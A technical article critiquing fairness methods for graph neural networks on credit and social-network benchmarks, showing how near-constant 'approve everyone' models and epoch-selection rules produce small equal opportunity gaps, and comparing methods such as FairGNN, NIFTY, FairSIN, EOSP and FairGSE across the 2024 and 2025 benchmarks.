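A bank that lends to everybody has a true-positive rate of 100% in every group, so its equal opportunity gap is zero. Several methods for fair graph networks reach small gaps on the Credit Defaulter dataset by predicting the positive class for nearly everyone. The gap also depends on when training stops, and some researchers choose the stopping point by looking for a small gap.

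### Approving almost everyone

Ye and colleagues compared nine models on Credit Defaulter and published their false-positive rates, which most papers leave out. Label 1 means a cardholder will pay, so the false-positive rate is the share of defaulters the model would approve. The table shows an ordinary GCN and five fairness methods built on it. FairVGNN masks features that reveal the group, FairSIN adds information about neighbours from the other group, and FairGSE is Ye and colleagues' own method.

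| Model | False-positive rate | ΔEO | ΔSP | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.0% | 12.3 | 14.6 | 75.7% | 0.74 |
| DAB-GNN | 78.4% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 77.0% | 0.62 |
| FairGP | 84.7% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 78.0% | 0.64 |
| FairVGNN | 90.7% | 1.4 | 3.1 | unclear | 0.71 |
| FairSIN | 99.8% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 77.9% | 0.72 |
| FairGSE | 41.5% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 75.1% | 0.75 |

(FairVGNN's published accuracy is identical to its AUC, down to the standard deviation, so it is probably a copying error.)

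The four models with gaps below 1.5 points would approve more than three quarters of defaulters, and FairSIN would approve practically all of them. FairSIN's accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it wrongly refused only about 0.07% of the people who would pay, so its gap could hardly have been large. Younger cardholders make up 8.4% of the people who would pay. Even if everyone wrongly refused had been young, the gap would have been only 0.07/8.4, or about 0.8 percentage points.

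About 78% of the cardholders in Credit Defaulter pay, so approving everyone is 78% accurate, two points better than the GCN. A training penalty on differences between groups can therefore push the model towards approving everyone without any loss of accuracy. Ye and colleagues call this the "FPR shortcut". When they trained FairGSE without the component that reweights edges, its gaps on Credit Defaulter stayed fairly small, but its false-positive rate was much higher than the full version's.

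On the two Pokec graphs, 51% and 54% of users have label 1, so the shortcut of predicting 1 for everybody would be about 19 points less accurate than the GCN on Pokec-n and 16 points less accurate on Pokec-z. Every model that Ye and colleagues tested on Pokec-n had a false-positive rate between 18% and 33%. The rates varied more on Pokec-z, where FairVGNN averaged 59% and FairSIN 38%. Both had standard deviations above 20 points, so some runs probably came much closer to a constant prediction than others. FairVGNN's gap on Pokec-z was still slightly larger than the GCN's, at 2.4 points compared with 2.1.

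FairGSE's improvement on Credit Defaulter looks more genuine. Its accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it approves about 80% of payers, compared with 82% for the GCN, so it didn't shrink the gap by approving more people. The paper's headline claim of a 39% reduction in false positives is less convincing. That figure matches a comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n, where FairGSE's rate was 18.5% and FairVGNN's was 30.4%. FairGP's rate on the same graph was 19.0%, so FairGSE barely improved on the best competitor.

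Approving everyone satisfies equal opportunity, because nobody who deserves a loan is refused, but Hardt and colleagues meant the criterion for lenders that also care about their losses. In their credit-score study, a lender loses about 4.6 units on a default for each unit it earns on a good loan. At that ratio, approving 100 typical people from Credit Defaulter would lose about 23 units (78 − 22 × 4.6), while the GCN's decisions would earn about 17 units and FairGSE's about 20. Accuracy counts approving a defaulter and refusing a good borrower as equal mistakes, so a benchmark that relies on it doesn't penalize approving everyone the way a lender would.

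The metrics usually reported with equal opportunity don't reveal this problem either. A model that approves everyone also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, so adding the same amount to every score can get everyone approved without changing the AUC. FairSIN's decisions are almost useless, yet its AUC of 0.72 is close to the GCN's 0.74.

This also means that FairSIN's scores may be better than its decisions. With a higher threshold, FairSIN would refuse more defaulters, and measuring the gap at the GCN's false-positive rate would be a better test of the method. Kariotakis and Konar compare demographic parity gaps among methods that keep at least 98% of the original network's AUC. This excludes methods that ruin the ranking, but a method that only moves everyone above the threshold would still qualify.

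### Finding near-constant models in published tables

Many papers report only accuracy, F1 and the two gaps. For example, the main comparison in *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes neither AUC nor false-positive rates. Accuracy and F1 are still enough to detect a model that always predicts 1.

If a share $p$ of people have a positive label, such a model has an accuracy of $p$, a precision of $p$ and a true-positive rate of 1. Its F1 is therefore

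$$F1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

| Dataset | Base rate | Accuracy if always 1 | F1 if always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Defaulter | 77.88% | 77.88% | 87.56% |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Pokec-z | 54% | 54% | 70% |
| Pokec-n | 51% | 51% | 68% |
| Bail | 37.6% | 37.6% | 54.7% |

In Ye and colleagues' table, FairSIN's accuracy and F1 on Credit Defaulter are exactly 77.88% and 87.56%. On German Credit, *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* reports an accuracy of 69.8% and an F1 of 82.1% for FairGNN, very close to the constant model's 70.0% and 82.4%. A reader needs to check both accuracy and F1, because on Pokec-z the GCN's F1 is also about 70%, but with an accuracy of 70%, it is doing much more than predicting 1 for everyone.

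The same two numbers also reveal models that are only partly constant. Write accuracy as $a$ and F1 as $f$, both as shares. The definition of F1 can be rearranged to give the share of all people who are true positives:

$$t = \frac{f(1-a)}{2(1-f)}.$$

The true-positive rate is then $t/p$, and the false-positive rate is $1 - (a-t)/(1-p)$. These formulas are exact for one model on one test set and approximate for averages over several runs. For the GCN on Credit Defaulter, the second formula gives a false-positive rate of 45%, compared with the published 46%.

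The formula suggests that FairGNN approved about 99% of good risks and 98% of bad ones on German Credit. Its equal opportunity gap was 2.0 points, compared with 28.8 for the GCN. Most of that reduction probably comes from approving nearly everybody. FairGNN also ranked clients less accurately, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with the GCN's 0.74.

The calculation can also show that a method did not take the shortcut. On Bail, Yang and colleagues report that FairSIN reduced the GCN's gap from 5.3 to 2.8 points. The formula gives both models a true-positive rate of about 76% and a false-positive rate of about 5%, so FairSIN did not narrow the gap by substantially changing either rate.

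Standard deviations can also help explain a small gap. As the previous section noted, the MLP's small gap on Credit Defaulter comes partly from approving most people, including defaulters. Qian and colleagues report this gap as 1.78 ± 3.56, a standard deviation exactly twice the mean. Five runs produce this ratio when four have a gap of zero.

The other results fit the same explanation. If four of the five MLPs predicted 1 for everyone, the fifth must have had the following scores to produce the published averages.

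| | Four constant runs | Fifth run | Resulting average | GCN's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.88% | 73.0% | 76.91 ± 1.94 | 73.6% |
| F1 | 87.56% | 81.4% | 86.32 ± 2.48 | 82.9% |
| ΔSP | 0 | 11.3 | 2.26 ± 4.51 | 11.5 |
| ΔEO | 0 | 8.9 | 1.78 ± 3.56 | 9.6 |

The fourth column gives the published averages and standard deviations, and all eight match. Qian and colleagues don't describe the individual runs, so this is an inference, but the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The one MLP that made real distinctions between people had about the same gap as the GCN, so the MLP's apparent fairness on this dataset is no evidence that the edges cause unfairness.

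### Which epoch to test

A network learns by passing through the training data many times. Each pass is called an *epoch*, and the model after epoch 200 makes somewhat different predictions from the model after epoch 150. Researchers use the validation nodes to choose one epoch and report that model's results on the test nodes. Qian and colleagues found three rules for this choice in the code of earlier methods:

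1. Discard epochs whose accuracy and AUC fall below thresholds set in advance. Among the rest, choose the one with the smallest fairness gaps. FairGNN's code uses this rule.
2. Choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The code for NIFTY, a fairness method by Agarwal and colleagues, does this.
3. Choose the epoch with the highest validation AUC. Agarwal and colleagues used this rule when they ran FairGNN as a competitor to NIFTY.

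The published comparison between NIFTY and FairGNN therefore also compared rule 2 with rule 3. To see how much the choice of rule matters, Qian and colleagues applied all three rules to NIFTY on German Credit. The last two columns below are reconstructed from accuracy and F1, which are consistent with a test set of 250 people, about 175 of them good risks.

| Rule | ΔEO | Accuracy | Good risks approved | Bad risks refused |
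|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: small gaps | 0.63 | 69.2% | 168 of about 175 | 5 of about 75 |
| 2: lowest loss | 4.62 | 69.2% | 157 of about 175 | 16 of about 75 |
| 3: highest AUC | 1.02 | 61.6% | 105 of about 175 | 49 of about 75 |

The model that approves nearly everyone has the smallest gap. The third model has almost the same gap and refuses about two thirds of the bad risks, but it also refuses about 70 good ones. The test set has so few women that one changed prediction moves the gap by almost two points, so the difference between 0.63 and 1.02 isn't meaningful.

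An earlier version of the paper extends the comparison to other datasets.

| Method and dataset | ΔEO, rule 1 | ΔEO, rule 2 | ΔEO, rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIFTY, Bail | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| NIFTY, Credit Defaulter | 11.2 | 9.5 | 12.1 |
| FairGNN, Pokec-z | 1.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| FairGNN, Pokec-n | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| FairGNN, NBA | 3.3 | 14.0 | 7.4 |

No rule always gives the smallest gap. Rule 1 selects for small gaps but gives the smallest one in only three of the six comparisons, counting German Credit. An epoch that looks fair on the validation nodes can be less fair on the test nodes. On NBA, the models selected by rules 1 and 2 have identical accuracy, and their counts of true positives differ by only three players (82 and 79), but their gaps differ by more than 10 points.

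*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) combines eight methods (one of them ordinary training), four network architectures and three stopping rules, and divides the variation in results among these factors. On Bail and Credit Defaulter, the stopping rule accounted for 48.5% of the variation in the equal opportunity gap, the architecture for 39.2%, and the fairness method for only 12.3%. On the Pokec graphs, the fairness method accounted for 69.1% and the stopping rule for 29.7%.

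Sasaki's results also show that a selection rule can favour near-constant models even when it ignores fairness. When the rule was to maximize validation accuracy, an ordinary GCN on Credit Defaulter had a gap of only 1.6 points, so fairness methods had little left to improve. The gap was 12.3 points in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The accuracy and F1 of Sasaki's GCN imply that it approved about 92% of defaulters. (This calculation corrects for an apparent swap of the F1 and AUC rows in Sasaki's table.) The two papers use versions of the graph with different numbers of edges, but the difference in approvals probably explains much of the difference between the gaps.

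Choosing the epoch with the smallest gap can also resemble choosing the luckiest of many training runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) compared the fairness of models from 200 separate training runs with that of models from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run, and found practically the same distribution. Changing the order of the training data for one epoch of fine-tuning improved fairness about as much as common bias-reduction methods.

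These experiments weren't specific to graphs, and a graph network that processes the whole graph at once has no data order to change. But they suggest that if researchers can choose the fairest epoch for a new method and not for the baseline, the new method may appear fairer even if it has no effect on fairness.

### Does a common rule solve the problem?

Qian and colleagues propose using one rule for every method:

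1. After each epoch, record accuracy, AUC, F1, ΔSP and ΔEO on the validation nodes.
2. Find the highest accuracy, AUC and F1 reached during the run. They may come from different epochs.
3. Keep the epochs that reach at least 95% of all three maximums.
4. Among these, choose the epoch with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 94%, 93%, 92%, 91% and 90%, and switch to a new epoch whenever it has a smaller sum than the best one so far.

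The algorithm is meant to allow slightly lower performance in exchange for more fairness, with thresholds that adapt to each dataset. As printed, however, the six thresholds have the same effect as one, because every epoch that passes at 95% also passes at 90% and the algorithm never resets the best sum between rounds. It therefore selects the epoch with the smallest gaps among all those that reach 90% of the maximums.

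This rule makes comparisons more consistent, but it favours near-constant models when most labels are positive. On Credit Defaulter, a model that always predicts 1 passes the accuracy test unless some epoch is more than 86.5% accurate (77.88/0.9). On German Credit, the limit is 77.8%. The models in Qian and colleagues' experiments average below 78% on Credit Defaulter and below 72% on German Credit. The constant model also passes on F1, and it can pass on AUC if its scores rank people well. Its gaps are zero, so no other epoch can have smaller ones. This rule produced the MLP results on Credit Defaulter, where four of five runs appear to be constant.

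On more balanced data, the rule guards against constant models. It excludes one on Pokec-z, where a constant model's accuracy is 54%, well below 90% of the GCN's 69%. On Bail, predicting 0 for everyone would also give a gap of zero, but the F1 score would be zero too.

One of Sasaki's three rules has the same weakness. It maximizes accuracy plus F1, minus half the sum of the two gaps. On Credit Defaulter, a constant model has zero gaps and scores 77.9 + 87.6 = 165.5. The GCN from Ye and colleagues' table would score 146, and FairGSE 154. With this rule and the H2GCN architecture, three fairness methods had gaps between 0.08 and 0.25 points, but their accuracy and F1 imply that they approved 95% to 98% of defaulters.

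A simple fix would be to replace accuracy with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. A constant model always scores 50%. The GCN on Credit Defaulter scores about 68%, so a floor at 90% of that, about 61%, would exclude constant models. The rule would still select a more lenient epoch over a stricter one if its gap were smaller, so the false-positive rates would still need checking.

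### What to report beside the gap

Four additions would let a reader judge most small gaps without reconstructing anything:

- **Both groups' true-positive and false-positive rates.** These show which group is worse off, how many undeserving applicants get loans, and whether a smaller gap comes from raising one group's rate or lowering the other's.
- **A constant-predictor baseline.** This needs no training, because its accuracy and F1 follow from the base rate. On Credit Defaulter, it would warn readers that a method with 77.9% accuracy and no gap may have learned nothing useful about who will pay.
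- **An MLP baseline.** It should have its own error rates in the table, since the MLP can be nearly constant too. Simpler models also make useful baselines. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, whose methods target demographic parity, found that most of their fair graph models did no better than logistic regression on the equal opportunity gap on Pokec-z. One of them had a gap of 15.8 points.
- **The rule for choosing the epoch.** It should be the same for every model, including the ordinary GCN and the MLP. Results under a second rule, such as lowest validation loss, would show whether a method's advantage depends on the choice.

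## Methods that reduce the gap and how they compare

Most fairness methods for graph networks try to make predictions independent of the sensitive attribute. Independence would guarantee demographic parity but not equal opportunity, although most papers report both gaps. The table lists one method of each kind.

| Method | What it changes | What it aims for | Whose group it must know |
|---|---|---|---|
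| EDITS | Features and edges, before training | The same data distribution in both groups | Everyone in the graph |
| FairGNN | Representations, during training | Representations that don't reveal the group | Some people in the graph |
| NIFTY | Representations, during training | The same output if a person's group is flipped | Everyone in the graph |
| EOSP | Training loss | Equal opportunity and demographic parity | People with training labels |
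| EqGNN | Training loss | Equalized odds | People with training labels |
| Group thresholds | Decisions, after training | Any criterion the user picks | A labelled sample and every new applicant |

### Changing the data

EDITS adjusts the graph's features and edges before any model is trained. This reduces the *Wasserstein distance* between the groups, which is the average distance the values in one group would have to move to match the distribution in the other.

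Suppose a credit record is 1 for everyone who would repay and 0 for everyone else, and 50 of 100 people in group 0 would repay, compared with 20 of 100 in group 1. The distance between the groups is 0.3. An editor could remove it by changing 30 defaulters' records in group 1 from 0 to 1. A bank that lends to everyone with a record of 1 would then accept all good borrowers in both groups, along with 30 defaulters. The editor could instead change 30 good borrowers' records in group 0 from 1 to 0, which would leave true-positive rates of 40% in group 0 and 100% in group 1. Both edits reduce the distance to zero and equalize the lending rates, but the equal opportunity gap is zero after the first and 60 percentage points after the second. The objective doesn't distinguish between them because it doesn't use the labels.

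Other methods change only the edges, or how the model uses them. FairDrop deletes some edges to weaken group homophily. FairWalk and CrossWalk modify DeepWalk, an older technique that learns a person's representation from random walks along the edges and ignores node features. FairWalk balances how likely the walk is to step to each group. If nine of Anna's ten contacts belong to her own group, an ordinary walk steps from Anna to someone outside it 10% of the time, and a fully balanced walk would do so half the time.

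### Training against an adversary

FairGNN, by Dai and Wang, trains two networks against each other. The first is a graph network that predicts the label. The second, the *adversary*, tries to guess each person's group from the representation the graph network has computed. Training alternates between two updates:

1. The adversary adjusts its weights to guess the group more accurately.
2. The graph network adjusts its weights to reduce

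$$\text{prediction loss} - \lambda \times \text{adversary's loss},$$

where λ controls how much accuracy the network may sacrifice to confuse the adversary.

If no adversary can predict the group from the representation better than by guessing from the group sizes alone, the representation is independent of the group. Everything computed from it is also independent of the group, so both groups get positive predictions at the same rate.

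This is the wrong target for equal opportunity when base rates differ. In the example above, a perfect predictor of repayment has a true-positive rate of 100% in both groups. But an adversary given its predictions can guess "group 0" for good borrowers and "group 1" for defaulters, and be right about 130 of the 200 people (65%), compared with about 100 by random guessing. FairGNN's training would therefore penalize a predictor that already satisfies equal opportunity.

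Many people don't disclose their group, so FairGNN also includes an estimator, a separate network that learns from the people whose group is known. It predicts the group of everyone else, so the adversary has a target for each person. In *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues object that the people who disclose are often unrepresentative. In software engineering, for instance, men may be more willing than women to state their gender, so the estimator would learn from few women and misclassify many of the women who didn't disclose.

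### Flipping the sensitive attribute

NIFTY copies the graph, flips each person's sensitive attribute in the copy, and penalizes the network if a person's representation differs between the two. The aim is *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person's prediction would stay the same if they belonged to the other group. NIFTY also makes small random changes to features and edges, so that the network learns to be stable under them.

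The copy is a poor substitute for that counterfactual because it keeps most of the person's other features and contacts, whereas someone who really belonged to the other group would probably have different contacts and perhaps a different income. In the four-neighbour model of loan applicants, the score uses only credit records, so flipping everyone's group would change no score. The model therefore passes this test, yet its equal opportunity gap is 16 points. NIFTY can stop a network from using S directly, but it has no term that compares true-positive rates or selection rates between groups.

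### Penalizing the gap itself

A more direct approach is to add the gap to the quantity that training minimizes. Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information*, do this with a method they call EOSP. Its penalty for equal opportunity is

$$L_{EO} = \left|\frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{i \in P_1} p_i - \frac{1}{|P_0|}\sum_{j \in P_0} p_j\right|,$$

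where $P_s$ contains the people in group $s$ with a positive training label and $p_i$ is the predicted probability for person $i$. A second penalty, $L_{SP}$, makes the same comparison between everyone with a training label in each group. The network then minimizes its usual loss plus $\alpha L_{EO} + \beta L_{SP}$.

The penalty uses probabilities because a yes-or-no prediction doesn't change when a weight moves slightly, so it would give training no direction in which to adjust the weights. However, the penalty can be zero while the gap is large. If all good borrowers in one group have a probability of 0.6, while half of those in the other group have 0.9 and half have 0.3, both averages are 0.6 and the penalty is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the true-positive rates are 100% and 50%.

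Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy both criteria at once. But as shown earlier, any useful model that does so must have unequal false-positive rates when base rates differ.

EOSP was added to seven models, two ordinary and five designed for fairness, on five datasets. These are the results for an ordinary GCN, with balanced accuracy instead of accuracy.

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy, GCN | Balanced accuracy, with EOSP | ΔEO, GCN | ΔEO, with EOSP |
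|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 59.7% | 60.0% | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Credit Defaulter | 64.2% | 64.3% | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| Bail | 91.1% | 91.9% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| NBA | 65.5% | 67.9% | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Pokec-n | 64.7% | 66.3% | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The Credit Defaulter result is the most convincing because all seven models had a smaller gap with EOSP there and none lost balanced accuracy. The GCN's balanced accuracy and F1 imply that it approved about 75% of payers and 47% of defaulters with EOSP, compared with 78% and 50% without it, so it didn't get its smaller gap by approving nearly everyone.

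Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. Across all 35 comparisons, EOSP reduced the gap in 28 and increased it in seven, including three on Pokec-n. Each NBA test set has only about 13 well-paid overseas players, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the gap by more than seven percentage points.

EOSP also had more chances to find a good result, because Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues tuned it but kept the original models' settings fixed. For each model, they tried 15 combinations of α and β and kept the one with the best validation score, which rewards small gaps. With EOSP, GraphSAGE's demographic parity gap on German Credit still rose from 7.0 to 11.6 points. They then extended the search to 25 combinations, which reduced the gap to 8.4 points, still above the original.

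In a wider search on German Credit, the penalties controlled the gaps only loosely. With both weights at 0.9, the demographic parity gap was exactly zero, but the equal opportunity gap was 8.2 points, at a balanced accuracy of 61.0%. With α = 0.04 and β = 0.5, the equal opportunity gap was only 0.03 points, despite a much weaker penalty on it, and the balanced accuracy was 62.5%. Chance probably explains much of this difference, because the test set has only about 50 women who are good risks.

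### Conditioning on the label

An adversary can also be used to equalize error rates if it is given the true label. Of the 70 good borrowers in the earlier example, 50 belong to group 0, so an adversary given the label "good borrower" will predict group 0 even without seeing the model's output. A perfect prediction of repayment adds no information to the label, so a perfect predictor is not penalized. The adversary can improve on its guess only if the model's predictions differ between the two groups among good borrowers or among defaulters.

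EqGNN, which Singer and Radinsky proposed for graph networks, is based on this idea. It has a sampler that learns how common each group is among people with a given label and draws an artificial group for each person at that rate. A discriminator is then trained to tell the real groups from the artificial ones. If it can't, the prediction contains no information about the group beyond what the label provides, so the prediction satisfies equalized odds. Applying the same test only to people with a positive label would give equal opportunity. The discriminator needs labels, so it can be trained only on the labelled part of the graph.

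Group thresholds, described earlier, are even simpler. They are often illegal in lending, but they would be a useful research baseline because they target equal opportunity directly and take almost no compute. Neither of the two large benchmarks described below includes them.

### Does one information bound limit both gaps?

Ye and colleagues' method, FairGSE, gives every existing edge a trainable weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to increase the graph's structural entropy, which is high when links are spread evenly and often connect different groups. A second term keeps the reweighted graph similar to the original. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 2.4 to 1.4 points and accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.1%. On Pokec-z, the gap fell from 2.1 to 1.4 points and accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.3%.

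The paper supports the method with a theorem that gives both gaps the same limit:

$$\Delta_{SP} \le \sqrt{2(H^{\max} - H)} \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{EO} \le \sqrt{2(H^{\max} - H)},$$

where $H$ is the structural entropy in bits and $H^{\max}$ is supposed to be its highest possible value. The argument for demographic parity has three steps. First, $H^{\max} - H$ equals the information that a random walker's position gives about the group. Second, the network computes its representations $R$ from the graph, so they can't contain more information about the group than the position does. Third, if the representations contain little information about the group, the groups' selection rates must be close.

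The step to equal opportunity, as noted earlier, consists only of conditioning on the label, and the appendix adds no further assumption. The step fails because conditioning can increase the information. Write $I(R;S)$ for the information that the representation gives about the group, and $I(R;S \mid Y)$ for the same quantity among people whose label is known. Then

$$I(R;S \mid Y) \le I(R;S) + I(S;Y \mid R).$$

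The last term is the information the label gives about the group once the representation is known. The theorem limits only $I(R;S)$, and the last term can be large even when $I(R;S)$ is zero.

The obvious extra assumption that could make the theorem hold is that the last term is zero, meaning that the label gives no information about the group beyond what the representation gives. But if the representation also gives no information about the group, neither does the label, so the groups have equal base rates. Perfect independence would therefore guarantee equal opportunity only in populations where equal opportunity doesn't conflict with demographic parity.

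The bound has another problem that affects both gaps. The formula for $H^{\max}$ adds the entropy of the group, $H(S)$, to the number of bits needed to identify a node, $\log_2 n$. Knowing which node the walker is on already tells us its group, so $\log_2 n$ alone is enough. No graph can therefore reach $H^{\max}$, and the bound can never be smaller than $\sqrt{2H(S)}$. This is at least 93 percentage points on Credit Defaulter and more than 130 on both versions of Pokec, however the edges are weighted. FairGSE's results may well be genuine, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

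### The 2024 benchmark

The papers that introduce these methods each use their own data splits and settings. Dong and colleagues compared ten methods under one protocol, on seven datasets with three runs each. Seven of the methods aim at group fairness. The table gives accuracy in percent, then the equal opportunity gap in points. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

| Method | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | German | Credit | Bail | AMiner-S | AMiner-L |
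|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0 / 9.0 | 68.1 / 17.2 | 66.9 / 23.4 | 76.4 / 19.2 | 86.7 / 6.9 | 90.0 / 12.3 | 91.2 / 8.9 |
| EDITS | – | – | 62.3 / 2.2 | 71.0 / 7.7 | 91.0 / 4.6 | – | – |
| FairEdit | – | – | 65.9 / 10.1 | 71.0 / 0.9 | 83.9 / 7.0 | – | – |
| FairGNN | 66.4 / 0.3 | 66.8 / 9.8 | 67.3 / 9.3 | 79.9 / 1.6 | 90.8 / 3.6 | 92.2 / 6.3 | – |
| NIFTY | 63.4 / 3.3 | 68.3 / 6.2 | 64.1 / 3.4 | 65.6 / 9.9 | 86.5 / 3.1 | 89.3 / 0.7 | 91.9 / 6.6 |
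| FairVGNN | 67.5 / 2.4 | 68.1 / 7.6 | 70.1 / 1.8 | 78.7 / 7.3 | 85.7 / 5.6 | – | – |
| DeepWalk | 66.4 / 7.3 | 63.6 / 4.9 | 62.5 / 13.7 | 71.6 / 5.8 | 90.1 / 4.5 | 86.4 / 11.5 | 88.5 / 11.1 |
| FairWalk | 64.6 / 0.2 | 61.1 / 0.1 | 68.7 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 4.4 | 75.3 / 1.3 | 79.8 / 2.5 | 96.2 / 2.4 |
| CrossWalk | 58.0 / 1.3 | 61.6 / 1.5 | 63.9 / 4.6 | 67.1 / 1.2 | 88.1 / 1.7 | 79.7 / 2.2 | 96.2 / 4.5 |

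The fairness methods produced a smaller gap than the GCN in 37 of the 38 cases where they ran. In the exception, FairEdit on Bail, the gap was 0.2 points larger. Some of these improvements reduced accuracy little or not at all. FairGNN nearly closed a nine-point gap on Pokec-z, and NIFTY nearly closed a 12-point gap on AMiner-S.

FairWalk and CrossWalk rank best on both ΔSP and ΔEO. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the absence of node features, which can contain bias, and recommend the two methods to users who care most about these metrics and less about performance. Near-random predictions could also explain some of these results. On the two credit datasets, the AUCs of FairWalk and CrossWalk are between 51% and 56%, close to the 50% of random scores, which would also accept good borrowers in both groups at the same rate. The evidence for FairWalk is stronger on AMiner-L, where it beat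 the GCN on accuracy, AUC and the gap.

FairGNN's AUC on Credit Defaulter is also low, at 57%. Its mean accuracy is 79.9% with a standard deviation of 14.1 points, which would require at least one of the three runs to reach 88%. No other model in the benchmark comes close to 88% on this dataset, so either the mean or the standard deviation is probably wrong.

The best method depends on the criterion and the dataset. Besides the two usual gaps, Dong and colleagues report the largest difference in performance between groups. FairGNN and FairEdit do best on this measure, and the random-walk methods do worse. On German Credit, FairVGNN has the smallest equal opportunity gap, but its performance differs by 17.1 points between men and women, compared with 2.9 for the GCN. Dong and colleagues conclude that one method can hardly do well on all three metrics. For equal opportunity alone, the best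 method is FairVGNN on German Credit, FairEdit on Credit Defaulter and FairWalk on Bail.

The three methods for individual fairness can widen group gaps. REDRESS, which is designed to preserve the ranking of who is most similar to whom, increased the equal opportunity gap on Pokec-z from 9.2 to 20.6 points, while accuracy fell from 65.7% to 62.4%. On German Credit, the gap rose from 23.3 to 37.6 points and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.1%.

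### The 2025 benchmark

Sasaki's October 2025 benchmark is much less favourable to fairness methods. It adds three large graphs of people from the knowledge bases YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, with edges for relationships such as parent and child. In YAGO and DBpedia, the task is to separate people in politics, government and academia from people in the arts, and the groups are Western and non-Western nationalities. In Wikidata, the task is to identify politicians, and the groups are men and women. As in Pokec, neither label is the better outcome.

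These are some of the results for a GCN when training stops at the highest validation accuracy, again with accuracy first and the gap second. Pokec-n here is a sample of about 6,000 users.

| Method | Credit | Bail | Pokec-n | YAGO | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 78.2 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 2.7 | 66.5 / 12.9 | 69.9 / 33.3 | 54.9 / 9.5 | 67.1 / 0.8 |
| FairGNN | 78.3 / 1.8 | 91.2 / 1.5 | 66.6 / 8.5 | 66.5 / 27.5 | 56.7 / 12.9 | 66.5 / 0.2 |
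| NIFTY | 78.4 / 2.4 | 90.9 / 3.8 | 66.8 / 12.7 | 71.3 / 32.0 | 59.1 / 11.2 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| FairSIN | 78.6 / 2.5 | 91.2 / 2.9 | 67.1 / 10.9 | 71.1 / 32.7 | 60.0 / 17.6 | 73.0 / 13.7 |
| FairDrop | 78.0 / 0.7 | 90.4 / 2.6 | 63.9 / 12.1 | 61.6 / 17.2 | 56.0 / 6.2 | 66.7 / 1.7 |

Across all seven fairness methods and nine graphs, the methods had a smaller gap than the plain GCN in only 25 of 51 cases, which is no better than chance. NIFTY and FairSIN often improved accuracy but widened the gap, which Sasaki notes was not their purpose.

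Much of the difference between Sasaki's results and the 2024 benchmark comes from the plain GCN, which had a smaller gap in Sasaki's experiments and so left the fairness methods less to improve. On Credit Defaulter, the GCN's gap was 19.2 points in Dong and colleagues' experiments and 1.6 points for Sasaki's near-constant model. On Bail, the gaps were 6.9 and 2.7 points, respectively. Dong and colleagues chose settings by the lowest validation loss, while Sasaki's table uses the highest validation accuracy.

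Sasaki also correlated accuracy with the gap across all combinations of method, network type and stopping rule, where a positive correlation means that more accurate models tend to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.84 on YAGO, 0.75 on DBpedia and 0.65 on Wikidata, compared with 0.13 on Credit Defaulter and −0.52 on Bail. Sasaki interprets this as a stronger trade-off in knowledge graphs. That may be right, but the correlation also includes badly trained networks. Networks that guess almost at random have low accuracy and small gaps, so including them produces a positive correlation even if a careful user could have both accuracy and fairness.

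On the knowledge graphs, network type accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in the equal opportunity gap, while the stopping rule accounted for 49.5% and the fairness method for 48.3%. FairDrop had the most combinations of these choices that no other combination beat on every metric at once, with 17 on DBpedia and 13 on Wikidata, compared with 7 and 9 for plain training. On YAGO, it halved the gap but lowered accuracy by eight points.

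### Training with partial or missing group data

Wang and colleagues designed their method, FGLISA, for graphs in which only some people have disclosed their group. They aimed to avoid two weaknesses of estimators like FairGNN's.

An estimator of missing sensitive attributes can rely on irrelevant features. FGLISA therefore separates what it learns about each person into a part related to the sensitive attribute and a part unrelated to it, and penalizes any correlation between them. It infers the missing groups from the related part only.

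If a network can update its estimates of people's groups while it is being trained to shrink the gap, it can reclassify a few successful male applicants as women, which shrinks the measured gap without changing who gets a loan. FGLISA prevents this by learning the groups first and then freezing them, so the fairness penalty can affect only the predictions. The penalty extends demographic parity to uncertain groups, so the method doesn't target equal opportunity.

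| Method | Credit Defaulter | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78.1 / 9.6 | 69.9 / 6.2 | 68.9 / 7.8 |
| FairGNN | 68.7 / 11.5 | 68.9 / 4.5 | 72.6 / 4.4 |
| FairGKD | 74.1 / 5.0 | 69.4 / 3.3 | 68.0 / 3.4 |
| FairAC | 69.7 / 5.3 | 68.4 / 3.1 | 67.5 / 3.3 |
| FGLISA | 75.8 / 4.7 | 69.5 / 2.8 | 67.3 / 2.5 |

FGLISA has the smallest gap on all three graphs and is 0.4 to 2.3 points less accurate than the GCN. Its gap is less than one point smaller than the next-best method's on each graph, a difference within the variation between runs. FairAC, which fills in missing node features, has almost as small a gap on both versions of Pokec.

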